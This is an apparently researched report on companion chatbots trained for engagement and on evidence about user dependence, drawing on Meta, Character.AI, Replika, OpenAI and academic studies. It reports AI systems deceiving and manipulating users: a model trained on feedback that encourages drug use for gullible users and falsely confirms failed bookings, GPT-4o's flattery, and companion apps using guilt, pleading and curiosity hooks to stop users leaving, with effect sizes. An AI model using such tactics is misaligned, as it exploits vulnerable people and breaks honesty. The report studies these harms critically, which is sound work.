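The fullest recent account of optimising a chatbot for engagement comes from Meta, which lets people create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind those characters. The stated goal was to raise engagement "breadth", roughly how regularly people use the characters, and "depth", how much they use them once they start. Meta released eight versions to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

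Meta's engineers took their main score from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The engineers also built models that predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or press thumbs-up, but found them too easy to exploit to use directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. For instance, users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained on that signal could learn to flatter. The engineers instead used these models to help pick training examples.

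The team also learned to distrust very high scores from its reward model. In 70.7% of comparisons, the reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's reply above the previous version's, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% when real people used version 12. The team now tries to keep that rate below 65%. This limit protects engagement from a faulty score, while Meta's separate safety tests are meant to protect users from a model that raises engagement in a harmful way. Nie and colleagues' list of the main reply characteristics they monitored includes length, emojis, positive sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals, but not encouraging reliance.

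Two papers from 2026 concern Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, which is closer to therapy than to companionship. *SAGE* (2026) describes trials of different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape the chatbot's behaviour. The developers first discard any prompt that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests). They then compare the rest mainly on next-day retention. They defend this choice partly by arguing that they can't measure longer-term clinical benefit unless people come back.

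*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training that uses the predicted chance that an Ash user will return. The paper says that retention is not the objective, and cites an association between use of Ash and improvement on a depression questionnaire. Ash's developers at least put a safety check ahead of the engagement metric, as an STPA analyst would want, but the check can catch only behaviour that somebody thought to test for.

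Chai still uses reward models and rejection sampling, which means generating several replies and keeping the best, according to its *Applied Research* page. The company says there that only better AI increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement".

### What Character.AI has disclosed

Much less is public about Character.AI. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the Florida mother's lawsuit, cites an August 2024 report by the news site Axios and says the company had claimed to use a "closed-loop strategy". On this account, Character.AI trained its own language model, ran its chatbots on it, and fed the usage data back into training. *Investing in Character AI* (2023), by a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, described much the same idea. It predicted that companies connecting "user engagement back into their underlying model" would be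 among the biggest winners in AI.

A closed loop could mean several kinds of training. Character.AI might have trained its model to imitate the conversations on its servers, without scoring them. It might have trained a reward model on data about which replies people answered, as Chai did, or used ratings or paid annotators. Each method would affect the chatbot's behaviour differently. Neither the complaint's summary nor the investor's post shows which one Character.AI used, how much weight it gave safety against engagement, or whether it treated minors' conversations differently.

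Statsig, which sells software for running experiments, says that Character.AI relied on live tests and judged success by how entertaining and safe the conversations were. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Character.AI adopted a more efficient model design after finding that it did not hurt engagement much. If these second-hand accounts are right, the company measured engagement when it changed the model, but this does not show that it trained the model to maximise engagement.

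In August 2024, when Google licensed its technology, Character.AI announced that it would make more use of other companies' models "alongside our own" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It said this would free resources for post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a mass of text. The Garcia complaint alleges that the company had moved "exclusively" to post-training. In either case the loop could have continued, because developers normally apply a reward during post-training. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Kaiju, the company's own family of models, as designed for "engaging conversation", but that may only mean interesting conversation.

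### When users' approval becomes the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot learns to exploit vulnerable users. They used simulated users because training it on real vulnerable people would be unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their settings. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds.

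In one setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to encourage the drug use and to tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

At first every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for something like therapy. So Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% did. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the other 98% described independent people. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the rest sensible advice. The researchers showed this with two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits. They also report that the effect occurred even when the model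 was not told outright that a user was gullible.

A company that looked only at averages could easily miss this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. H-1, in which a user's reliance on the chatbot grows while their other support shrinks, may also affect a small share of users, so a good average would be poor evidence that a service avoids it.

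Two remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket but began talking users out of the trip.

The main objection to this experiment is that the simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers' instructions led them to. The reward was also based on approval rather than conversation length or retention. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give such feedback. That assumption seems modest, but it supports the claim that training can produce harmful replies and gives little indication of how often it does.

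A milder case occurred in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

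OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The explanation is OpenAI's own diagnosis rather than a controlled result, because several changes were released at once. It is consistent with what Meta's engineers found about thumbs-up ratings.

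By OpenAI's own account, the update's automated test results looked good and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and had not yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the launch process. Managers went with the users' reactions, a decision OpenAI now calls wrong. In STPA terms, the controller gave misleading feedback from many users more weight than accurate feedback from a few testers. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

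### Replies to a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful for studying the effects of engagement training because the user has just said she wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in between 11% and 23% of conversations across three sets, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

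The researchers then audited six popular apps, testing 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". No member of the public took part, despite the phrase "real farewells" in the abstract. Two of the researchers classified each reply.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, pressing for an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

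De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4-based companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

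| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

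All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity drove the response to the hint, while anger helped explain the extra messages in every manipulative condition. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

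A reward model of the kind Chai described in 2023 would probably learn from these conversations to score the hint above the plain goodbye. Chai's best-performing label counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, and the hint drew 3.6 on average while the plain goodbye drew almost none. An irritated "I said I'm going" would count as much as a happy answer.

The last column shows that pleading and grabbing made people want to quit, so a company that tracked retention might eventually drop those tactics. The hint kept people longest and did not measurably increase their wish to leave, so neither metric would give a company a reason to remove it.

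The participants were paid and used an unfamiliar chatbot for a single session, and a minute or so of extra chat is not dependence. Another experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but none of this shows what happens after months, which requires evidence about long-term users.

### Imitation, role-play and users' own requests

De Freitas and colleagues do not know why the apps reply this way. They mention optimisation, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. At least three explanations do not require an engagement metric.

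The simplest explanation for a chatbot's clinginess is imitation. Characters in fiction often beg each other not to leave, and Chai fine-tuned its model on novels. Chatbots also copy the conversation they are in. Meta's engineers hid emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up a habit from earlier turns and amplify it. A clingy manner might spread in the same way, without anyone rewarding it. Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear how much sycophancy in general comes from the original training text. But imitation can't account for their own result, because their model had already learned from that text and mostly behaved well before the feedback training.

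Role-play instructions probably explain some of the audit's findings. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character described as a possessive boyfriend may grab the user's arm because the role calls for it. This explanation fits Replika less well, because the researchers used newly created profiles there and still found manipulation in 31% of replies, although Luka's instructions to the model could be responsible. The Garcia complaint alleges that Character.AI's characters sometimes defied their creators' instructions, for example by behaving sexually when told not to. If that is true, the descriptions explain less, but disobeyed instructions are not evidence that the model was rewarded for engagement. Optimising for engagement could also favour possessive characters without training the model to be possessive, if a platform promotes the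 characters that people talk to most.

Users' own requests must explain much of what companions say. A lonely man may ask his companion to say it misses him, and it says so. This explanation is weakest for companions' replies to goodbyes, because the user has asked to end the conversation.

The audit also has a result that fits poorly with the engagement explanation. Chai has been the most open of these companies about selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps. The researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, so they may not have tested exactly what its users get, and the company may have changed its methods since 2023. Still, a company's public enthusiasm for engagement did not predict how often its app manipulated users who said goodbye. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion can let people go, but it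 doesn't settle the matter, because Flourish differs from the others in purpose, persona and business model all at once.

These explanations can also be true together. In a best-of-four system, imitation and the character's description determine which four drafts the chatbot writes, and the reward model determines which one the user reads. If one draft in ten is clingy and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest, about 34% of the replies users read will be clingy.

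Separate studies support each step of the argument, but none tests all the steps together in a live companion service. Chai's trials show that selecting for engagement increases use, the farewell experiments show that manipulative replies also increase it, and the simulations show that training on users' reactions can teach a model to manipulate. To test the whole sequence, a company would have to randomly assign users to versions trained on different targets, then compare what the chatbots wrote as well as how long people stayed. Chai and Meta have both done the random assignment, but not the full comparison.

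The remedy depends on what causes the clingy goodbyes. If they come from a character's description, changing the reward may not stop them, and the company has to change what creators can write or what the model will act out. If they come from the reward, a filter that blocks the worst lines may only teach the model gentler ways to keep the user talking, much as the booking assistant stopped lying and started discouraging the trip.

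## What heavy use does to users: the evidence on dependence

A chatbot's clingy goodbye can keep someone chatting for another minute. On the user's side of the control loop, the questions are whether months of such conversations make people dependent and whether dependence leaves them worse off. Some of the earliest detailed evidence comes from what Replika's users wrote about themselves.

### Looking after a Replika

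For *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched Replika's main Reddit community for posts containing words such as "lonely", "therapist" and "depressed". They coded 582 relevant posts from 500 accounts, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Of these, 218 described bad experiences and 144 described good ones, including some that described both.

Many of these users felt that Replika needed them. It told them that it was lonely and had missed them, and sometimes that it was anxious or depressed. One user felt guilty about not chatting enough and imagined the chatbot sitting by a phone, waiting. Another believed that their own low moods had "raised" a depressed Replika. Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, in which the user adopts the partner's supposed point of view and tries to meet its needs, sometimes neglecting their own. Psychologists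 already knew this pattern from dependent relationships between people. People who overuse an app like Instagram don't usually see it as having needs, and the usual measures of technology dependence leave role-taking out.

Role-taking, in which users feel that the chatbot needs them, gives people a reason to open the app even when they don't want to. Knowing that the chatbot isn't real doesn't always prevent this, since some users who said plainly that Replika was not real still felt that the relationship was real. Laestadius and colleagues think dependence grew out of a need for support, a chatbot that partly met the need, and the impression that the relationship was mutual. If so, a company can't simply remove the harmful feature and keep the helpful one, because being needed was part of what made users feel valued.

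The figures of 218 and 144 can't be read as rates of harm and benefit, because the search terms picked out people with mental health troubles, people often post when something has gone wrong, and most posts capture a single moment. Replika in those years combined a GPT-3 language model with scripted dialogue, so today's companions may behave differently.

More recent posts suggest that the problem persists. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts made between 2023 and 2025 in two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Difficulty with self-control was the largest group of themes, at about 39% of the posts in their breakdown, which is unsurprising given that one of the communities is about addiction. About 13% concerned relapse, recovery or finding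 support, which is more telling because it suggests that some people had tried to stop and found it hard.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Forum posts can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot, but an experiment can come closer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

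The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of chatting with three kinds of topic. People typed, spoke to a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive one. They talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as how history shaped technology. The researchers meant the personal topics to resemble use of a companion chatbot.

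The table gives regression coefficients for the end of the study, adjusted for each person's starting score. A minus sign means less of the thing measured.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Socialising with people (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice rather than text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
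| Personal rather than open topics | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not randomised) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between conditions are small, and some are counterintuitive. People who used the more human-seeming voice were less dependent than those who used plain text. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who type can imagine whatever personality suits them. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent. Most of these advantages faded among people who chatted for longer each day. Impersonal topics made a difference mainly among these heavier users. Those with impersonal topics became more dependent than those with open topics, but cut back less on seeing people.

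Even the randomised rows need some care, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent chatting, and the conditions affected that time. People chatted for 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If an expressive voice harms people only by keeping them talking, adjusting for time would hide the harm. The table shows roughly what a voice would do if people used it no longer than text.

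Randomisation gives no support to the finding in the last row, which sounds the most alarming, because participants chose for themselves whether to chat for five minutes or twenty. Someone having a lonely month may well choose to talk to ChatGPT for longer. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole study, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for both changes.

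The trial also included little heavy use. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Most had never tried a companion chatbot. Participants who had tried one tended to end the month more dependent on ChatGPT, though they may already have been prone to becoming attached to chatbots.

### Making the chatbot warmer on purpose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varying how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added or subtracted it in different amounts. The model joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user at the highest setting, and was cold and formal at the lowest. They randomly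 assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday.

Participants at first found the warmer models more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet "separation distress", a weekly rating of how sad participants felt when conversations ended, was 6 points higher with the warmer models and rose over the month. People who had used the warmer models were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as a divergence between wanting and liking, a pattern known from addiction research.

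The researchers then classified each person's trend and found that about 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one, one extra person showed this pattern, or one in 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These figures imply that about a fifth of the people given colder models showed it too, so the pattern is not enough to diagnose dependence, and part of it may be noise in the ratings. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the models at random.

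Both appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and the most effusive model put people off. A company that tuned its chatbot only for engagement could therefore unintentionally end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

Four weeks with a warmer model made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. Discussing personal matters left people with very slightly worse emotional health than discussing British politics did (0.06 of a standard deviation). Kirk and colleagues lean towards seeing this as a missed benefit rather than harm, because the politics group seems to have improved, though the evidence for that improvement comes from a comparison with people in a separate trial.

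A companion could also change how users feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which affirmed one group's views, challenged another's and stayed neutral with the third. A fourth group used no AI. People who used the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

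That result complicates H-1, the hazard in which reliance grows while other support shrinks. A user might still have dinner with her sister every Sunday but get less out of it, and a questionnaire about hours spent with family would not measure that change.

### What users gain

The first argument for companions is that people feel better during and just after a conversation. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt better after talking to the warmer models than after the colder ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this difference faded over the month. The loneliness study that Knox and colleagues cite also reported relief. For someone awake at night with nobody to call, an hour of relief is worth having even if it makes no difference by the end of the month.

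There is less evidence of lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over 21 days. It tests the question more directly than the ChatGPT trial because it used a real companion app and the comparison group had no chatbot. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

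Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had done more good to their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different. They may have noticed a benefit the scale missed, or they may have given Replika generous credit because they liked it. The trial found no general harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at the four-week follow-up. But only 155 people finished the main study, too few to detect a rare, serious effect.

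The most important claim for companion chatbots is that they have helped people through suicidal thoughts. Several of the suicidal users in Laestadius and colleagues' sample wrote that talking to Replika helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Maples and colleagues collected similar reports from students who used chatbots built on GPT-3. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, about 90% of those students were lonely, a far higher share than in comparable student populations.

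These reports deserve to be taken seriously because a person who got through a terrible night is the best source on what helped, though she can't know how the night would have gone without the app. The same uncertainty applies when users or their families say a chatbot made things worse. Reddit posts in the same study also show Replika responding to users in crisis by changing the subject or endorsing self-harm. The same service could have helped some people and harmed others, and we can't tell from these accounts how large either group is.

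### Which came first

A Gallup survey published in November 2026 measured exposure to AI companions among about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI as a companion must also have had a close friend. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

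Those who used AI as a companion were lonelier. Gallup says that it can't tell whether loneliness led them to the AI, the AI affected their social lives, or something else explains both. Each possibility would produce the same survey result:

- A student with no friends at a new school downloads a companion app because he is lonely. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect comes first.
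- A student with friends starts spending her evenings with a character, turns down invitations and becomes lonely. Here the companion does the harm.
- A student falls ill and misses a term, which leaves him both lonely and with a lot of time for chatbots. The companion may have no effect at all.

Selection is a related problem, because people who take up companions already differ from people who don't. Comparing the two groups therefore partly measures those existing differences. The lonely users whose posts Laestadius and colleagues studied generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. This weakens the claim that companions create loneliness, but a companion could still make it harder for a lonely person to recover.

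In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who chatted more intensively at the start tended to do so later as well, and also to use the chatbot more for companionship and confide in it more. Those who had come mainly for companionship tended to chat more intensively a year later, even after accounting for how intensively they had chatted at the start.

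People who were still heavy users at the second survey, a year after the first, had lower wellbeing, and less face-to-face contact seemed to explain most of that. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the second, but was linked to it through continued heavy use. The indirect effects were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, with chatbot conversations replacing human ones. They may be right, but they measured continued use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. A user whose friends had moved away six months earlier would also have more chats, less company and lower wellbeing. A three-week randomised comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of time with other people. The two results could both be right if displacement is slow, but only the study by Zhang and colleagues,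 which had the weaker design, covered a long enough period to detect a slow effect.

The year-long study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left the recruitment website. The heaviest users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but could only account for differences they had recorded. About a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using Character.AI, so even established users often leave. Everyone in the study was an adult, so it is a poor guide to fifteen-year-olds.

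Experiments provide causal evidence that relationship-seeking chatbots can increase users' attachment, but the evidence that companions cause lasting psychological harm to the average user is weak. The trials had ordinary adults use a chatbot for ten minutes a day, so they were unlikely to show what happens to an isolated person over a year.

### When user and chatbot persuade each other

Companion use can also reinforce a user's beliefs. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) borrows the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The paper applies the term to a feedback loop between a chatbot that tends to agree and a person who, like most people, welcomes agreement.

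Suppose a user writes that his colleagues have started whispering about him. The chatbot, whose training rewarded replies that people approved of, says that his suspicion makes sense. He takes this as an outside opinion, becomes more certain, and describes the next incident in stronger terms. The chatbot bases its replies partly on his earlier messages, so its agreement becomes stronger too. A friend might have got bored or suggested a harmless reason for the whispering.

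The same loop can also reinforce beliefs that aren't paranoid. If a user writes that nobody understands him the way the chatbot does, and the chatbot agrees, this strengthens his attachment to it. He then has less reason to talk to people who might disagree, and can become more dependent on the chatbot.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a person with some degree of paranoia who had seen something worrying at work. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personalities that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The simulation shows that this model drifts towards its partner's attitude, but it provides little evidence about how easily a person would do the same, because a program played the human and instructions set the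 starting attitudes.

The clinical evidence is still anecdotal. Two of the paper's contributors report similar dynamics among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics. The researchers expect the risk to be higher for people who jump to conclusions on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and for socially anxious people, who may prefer a partner that can't reject them. Isolation probably increases the risk for both groups, because it leaves fewer people to offer a second opinion.

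### A small model of the loop

A simple illustrative model shows how use and dependence could increase each other. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has estimated them from data. Each step in the model is one week.

U = u + kD

D(next) = (1 − r)D + aU

U is how much someone uses the companion this week, and D is how dependent they are on it. Lowercase u is how much they would use it anyway, out of curiosity or for fun. The feedback strength, k, is how much extra use each unit of dependence brings. Each week a share r of the dependence fades, perhaps because the user sees friends or gets busy, while each unit of use adds an amount a of dependence.

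Dependence settles when the amount fading, rD, equals the amount added, a(u + kD). Solving for D gives au/(r − ak), which works only if ak is smaller than r. With u = 1, a = 0.1 and r = 0.2, a user who starts with no dependence follows one of these paths:

| Feedback strength k | D after 4 weeks | D after 52 weeks | Where D settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
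| 1.5 | 0.37 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 5.20 | Never |

Raising k from 1 to 1.5 doubles the level at which dependence settles. At k = 2, the extra use replaces exactly as much dependence as fades, so the ordinary use u adds another 0.1 every week without end. But after four weeks, the four users are still hard to tell apart. If anything like this happens in real life, even a careful month-long trial could miss it. The model can't show that it does happen, but there are reasons to think k is above zero for some people, because the Character.AI users' habits reinforced themselves and little stops people from using a companion more. *How AI Companionship Develops (2025)* points out that companions are available around the clock, at little or no cost, and that users needn't worry about annoying them.

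The model leaves out the 24-hour limit on daily use and the fact that people lose interest, as Kirk and colleagues' participants began to, or quit. It also leaves out events such as bereavements, new jobs and software updates. D reduces something with many sides to a single number, and it measures neither harm nor benefit, so a person at D = 2 might be managing well.

The most important omission for H-1 is that r stays fixed. If the user at k = 2 had more support from other people and r rose to 0.3, her dependence would settle at 1, whereas halving her ordinary use would only slow its growth. If the user at k = 1.5, whose dependence was heading for a stable 2, lost touch with a few friends and r fell from 0.2 to 0.15, his dependence would never settle, even though the chatbot had not changed.

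## The missing signals about users' age, dependence and distress

A company needs information that distinguishes users whose dependence will level off from those whose dependence will keep growing before it can treat them differently. It may lack that information because nobody collects it, as when no person or program searches stored messages for signs of distress. A program may detect the problem without alerting anyone who could act. Or the right people may receive the information but misread it, as OpenAI's managers misread users' liking for the flattering version of GPT-4o.

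Much of the public evidence concerns ChatGPT, which only some people use as a companion, so that evidence is a rough guide to services built for relationships.

### Age

A service can ask for a date of birth, require an identity document or estimate a user's age from behaviour. Italy's data protection authority said that in early 2023 Replika did not verify ages or even block users who said they were minors. OpenAI began estimating ages in January 2026, more than three years after it launched ChatGPT. Its program uses the stated age, the age of the account, the hours of use and the topics of conversation. OpenAI gives users it estimates to be under 18 a restricted version, which it relaunched in August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens.

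Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would move users who seemed to be minors to its teen version (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved the accounts or asked for proof of age.

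A week may be too short to estimate age from a user's habits, and adult testers may not type or keep hours like children. But no estimate is needed when the user has just stated their age. The language model received the stated age, but this apparently had no effect on the program that sets the account's protections. A mother who sees ChatGPT address her daughter as a 13-year-old might well assume that the protections are on.

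An adult who is mistaken for a minor has to verify their age through an outside company to leave the teen version. Instead of estimating ages, a companion service could block sexual role-play for all users until they prove they are adults. That would more reliably address H-4, the hazard of minors taking part in sexual role-play, but every adult who wanted the feature would have to give up some anonymity.

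### Hours and patterns of use

Companies already have data on time spent. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). But the average could be this low even if a few teenagers used it heavily. If two in a hundred spent 200 minutes a day on it and the other 98 spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15.

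OpenAI also said that nearly half of teenagers who got a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Reuters story. Without a comparison group, this figure doesn't show that the reminders worked, because some of those chats would have ended anyway.

Common Sense Media's testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat every half hour could go all evening without seeing one. OpenAI's servers would have the total across chats, but the reminders don't appear to use it.

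Researchers at OpenAI suggested break reminders after the four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, but the idea was slow to reach anyone who could act on it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, covers the study and what followed. A fuller copy of the article on the MIT Media Lab website adds that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

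The colleagues raised a valid concern about the study's design, but a break reminder imposes little burden and is easy to dismiss, so it needs much weaker evidence than a measure such as a cap on hours.

### Dependence

Here are two invented users of a companion chatbot. The first five rows are in the company's records, and the last three are not.

| | Satisfied user | Dependent user |
|---|---|---|
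| Opens the app | Every night at ten | Every night at ten |
| Messages per night | 40 | 40 |
| Ratings | Mostly thumbs-up | Mostly thumbs-up |
| Subscription | Renewed twice | Renewed twice |
| Days missed this month | None | None |
| Sleep | Asleep by midnight | Awake until three, replaying the conversation |
| Friends | Sees them at weekends | Has stopped answering their messages |
| A night without the app | Reads a book | Can't settle, and checks every few minutes whether it is back |

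An engagement metric built from the first five rows gives these two people the same score. If the dependent user gets worse and starts opening the app at work too, her score rises above his, and a manager who sees only the scores would conclude that the product now suits her better.

Records of what users do when something interrupts their habit would be more informative than total use, because they bear on whether a person can stop. The company could check who returns within minutes of an outage, who deletes the app and reinstalls it the same week, and who says goodbye three times before leaving. None of these behaviours proves dependence. The company could also put the dependence questions from the MIT and OpenAI trial to a random sample of users before and after each update. It could then learn whether an update made people more dependent without having to identify any dependent individual.

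People outside the chatbot companies noticed dependence early. Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's policy staff looked into the app when its use grew during the pandemic. Steven Adler, who worked there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some staff thought it risky to keep supplying Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Dependent users' reaction to losing access was therefore public well before February 2023, but OpenAI, as a supplier, could only withdraw its model or change its rules.

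By October 2025 OpenAI was measuring what it calls emotional reliance, which means signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is close to the definition of dependence used here, but OpenAI looks for these signs in conversations, so it will mostly find users who talk about them. Someone who spends every night on a fantasy story and has dropped all her friends may never write anything that OpenAI would count as a sign of reliance.

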